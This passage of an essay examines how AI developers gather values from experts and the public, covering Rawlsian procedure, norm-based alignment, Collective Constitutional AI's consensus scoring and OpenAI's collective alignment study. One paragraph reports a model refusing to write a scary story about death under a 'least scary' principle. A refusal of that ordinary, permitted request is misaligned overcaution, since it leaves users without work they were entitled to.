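Developers can also learn about a group's preferences from experts. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes talks with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, which the company hopes might inform Claude's constitution. A cleric could explain what mourners in her tradition usually find comforting, even if none of a developer's annotators belonged to it. But clergy are not a representative sample of believers, and they may know less about what the least observant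 ones want.

### A fair procedure

Gabriel doubts that developers should begin by looking for the correct values. Even someone who found the true moral theory probably couldn't persuade everyone else, so building it into AI would mean imposing it on people who don't accept it. He calls the problem political rather than metaphysical, and asks how people who will continue to disagree could choose principles fairly.

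He considers several ways to settle on principles. People might already share some for different reasons, as with human rights, which African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thinkers have all defended. They could ask what they would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", the philosopher John Rawls's thought experiment in which people don't know their own beliefs or place in society. Or they could discuss the rules and vote on them.

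The veil of ignorance works well for the song example. Behind it, everyone has a 5% chance of belonging to the minority, and asterisks are a small inconvenience that would protect them if they did. Human rights offer less guidance. A right to protection from discrimination clearly bears on slurs, but it doesn't determine whether quoting one counts as discrimination.

Gabriel acknowledges this kind of vagueness, citing a review of 84 documents on AI ethics which found that they converged on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but differed substantially on what those principles meant. Africa, Central Asia and South and Central America were under-represented in the documents. An apparent global consensus can therefore have the same gaps as a preference dataset.

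He adds that a fair process should be able to cope with widespread moral error, because past societies accepted serious injustices as normal. No sample of today's population can meet this requirement by itself. A perfectly representative panel in one of those past societies would have approved of its injustices.

### Norms in place of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and argue that preferences are the wrong target. An annotator who marks one reply as less harmful is judging how well each reply meets a standard, not saying which one she would like to receive. Her vote is therefore information about that standard.

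Feedback that perfectly mirrored the population would also eventually go out of date, because preferences change as people learn and reflect, and they adapt to circumstances. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had few opportunities may become reconciled to having little. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) takes up the argument and describes preference data as a static snapshot that doesn't update as users and the world change.

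Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to follow norms suited to their role instead, as a self-driving car follows the rules of the road. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows a person's values, leaves hard choices to the person, and doesn't harm others on the person's behalf. On this view, the developer in the grief example asked the annotators the wrong question, because whether an assistant should presume anything about a stranger's religion matters more than how many annotators would want a prayer.

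The people a system affects should negotiate these norms, and each norm should have a justification that nobody could reasonably reject. Members of the minority can reasonably reject a rule under which the system prints slurs for other people's convenience, while the others lose little if it censors the slurs with asterisks. A historian studying the song might lose more, so the norm could make an exception for her.

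Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people may fail to agree. They suggest using norms that people *would* agree on, and letting people run separate systems where this doesn't burden anyone else. They also expect agreement on norms to be easier than agreement on how to compare everyone's preferences. The weak point is that someone has to guess what absent people would accept, and if the developer does this, the result depends on the designers' judgment again. On this view, representation matters most among the people who write the rules.

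### Asking the public to write the rules

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, had 1,002 American adults propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals, which drew 38,252 votes (Huang, Liao and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). The sample matched the population on age, gender, income and geography, but the survey company's tools didn't allow matching on race. The researchers also screened out people who had not read about or discussed generative AI, because pilots without this filter had produced poor data. They assumed that the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But the other 42% had not, so the filter may have removed a large part of the public.

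To guard against a tyranny of the majority, the researchers sorted participants into two groups by how they voted. They then scored each statement s by its group-aware consensus,

GAC(s) = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

and kept the statements that scored above about 0.72. A statement that 90% of one group and 50% of the other support scores only 0.45, so it fails. If support is equal in both groups, it has to reach about 85%.

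*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. This description understates the protection for a large group that votes as a bloc, but it is accurate for small or scattered minorities. Suppose participants had voted on a rule allowing the chatbot to print slurs when it quotes songs, and the minority made up 5% of each group. If everyone who didn't object agreed, support would be 86.5% in both groups. The rule would score 0.75 and pass.

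About half of the final list of 75 principles overlapped with Anthropic's constitution. The public's list put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Anthropic's had four principles about avoiding offence to people from non-Western or less industrialized societies, and one about content suitable for children. The public's list had no close equivalent of these, although the researchers had put respect for non-Western perspectives on the ballot. The voters were a representative sample of American adults, and in these cases Anthropic's staff gave people outside that group more explicit protection than the voters did.

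The rule for selecting statements also removed the most divisive ones. The examples that the researchers supplied to start the voting included one requiring the chatbot to put the common good above individual rights and another requiring it to put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither passed, so the constitution doesn't settle the conflict, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left trade-offs between principles to the model.

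They then trained two models that differed only in their constitution. The models were about equally capable, and human raters found little difference between them. The model with the public's constitution gave less stereotyped answers on all nine social dimensions of a standard bias test. On Santurkar and colleagues' opinion survey, however, it matched the views of every American political group 2 to 3 points less well than the other model. The researchers think this is because it declined to give opinions more often, in line with the public's rules on impartiality. People evidently want something other than their own opinions from an assistant, so a model can follow the public's wishes while mirroring its views less.

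Some effects may have surprised the voters, who had voted on abstract rules without seeing examples of what a model might do with them. For example, one of their principles favours the "least scary" response, and the model refused to write a scary story about death. The researchers also had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated this for specific principles.

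For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts. About a third lived in the United States, and all could read English. The company compared their rankings with those of a model applying OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

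The 80% figure may overstate how well the Spec matches participants' preferences. The model that applied the Spec had already been trained on human preference data, and OpenAI says this training probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. OpenAI also focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for later research.

OpenAI turned the gaps into proposed amendments, adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside. It did not ask participants whether the proposals matched what they had meant. OpenAI had good reason not to adopt every proposal automatically, because participants judged each case in isolation. Someone who approved of an erotic story was not considering the safety of children who use the same product. But this left OpenAI's staff to represent the children's interests.

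More recent exercises have reached more people but have not increased their control. Anthropic's survey of nearly 52,000 Americans covered hopes, fears and regulation, but respondents did not vote on principles for Claude. The survey was open to people aged 16 and over, including those who don't use AI, but it took place online and so excluded people without internet access. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* describes Global Dialogues, a programme launched in February 2025 that combines samples from many countries with discussion between participants. The organization says institutions use the results to inform policy and evaluate AI systems.

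### Participation without power

In all of these projects, the company chooses the sample and the questions, and it can ignore the answers. According to Lawfare, a legal-affairs publication, frontier developers design their systems around the views of a handful of employees, through opaque internal processes. OpenAI acknowledges that it is less likely to adopt changes that would sit higher in the Spec's hierarchy of rules.

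Anthropic's experience supports the objection. The company told participants in the 2023 project that it would use their rules to instruct its chatbot directly, and it trained a research model on them. But the constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 describes the company's own intentions.

Consulting the public without giving it control can also do harm. Coyne warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a company advertises the independence of its annotators while making most of the decisions itself. If the model then causes harm, the public appears to share the blame. Few people seem likely to give companies the benefit of the doubt, since only 15% of respondents in Anthropic's survey trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. Respondents trusted independent experts most, at 43%.

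One reply is that limited input still has an effect. Training on the public's constitution produced a measurably different model, and OpenAI adopted some of the changes suggested by its participants' rankings. A Lawfare article also describes published constitutions as a possible way to contest companies' decisions. These gains are real, but they let the public contribute evidence or criticism without giving it authority over those decisions.

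A more ambitious reply is to take the process away from the companies. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI laboratories and national governments. Her subject is how fast AI should advance, but a similar body could decide how assistants should handle political controversies. Companies could ignore even an independent assembly as easily as a survey, so they would have to commit in advance to accepting its decisions, or a law would have to make them.

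Such a commitment makes it less clear who is answerable when a model does harm. Coyne counts clear responsibility as a reason to leave some decisions with designers, and this may well be the better arrangement for an assistant's tone. But he thinks the public should have authority over political controversies, and a consultation that the company can set aside does not give the public that authority.
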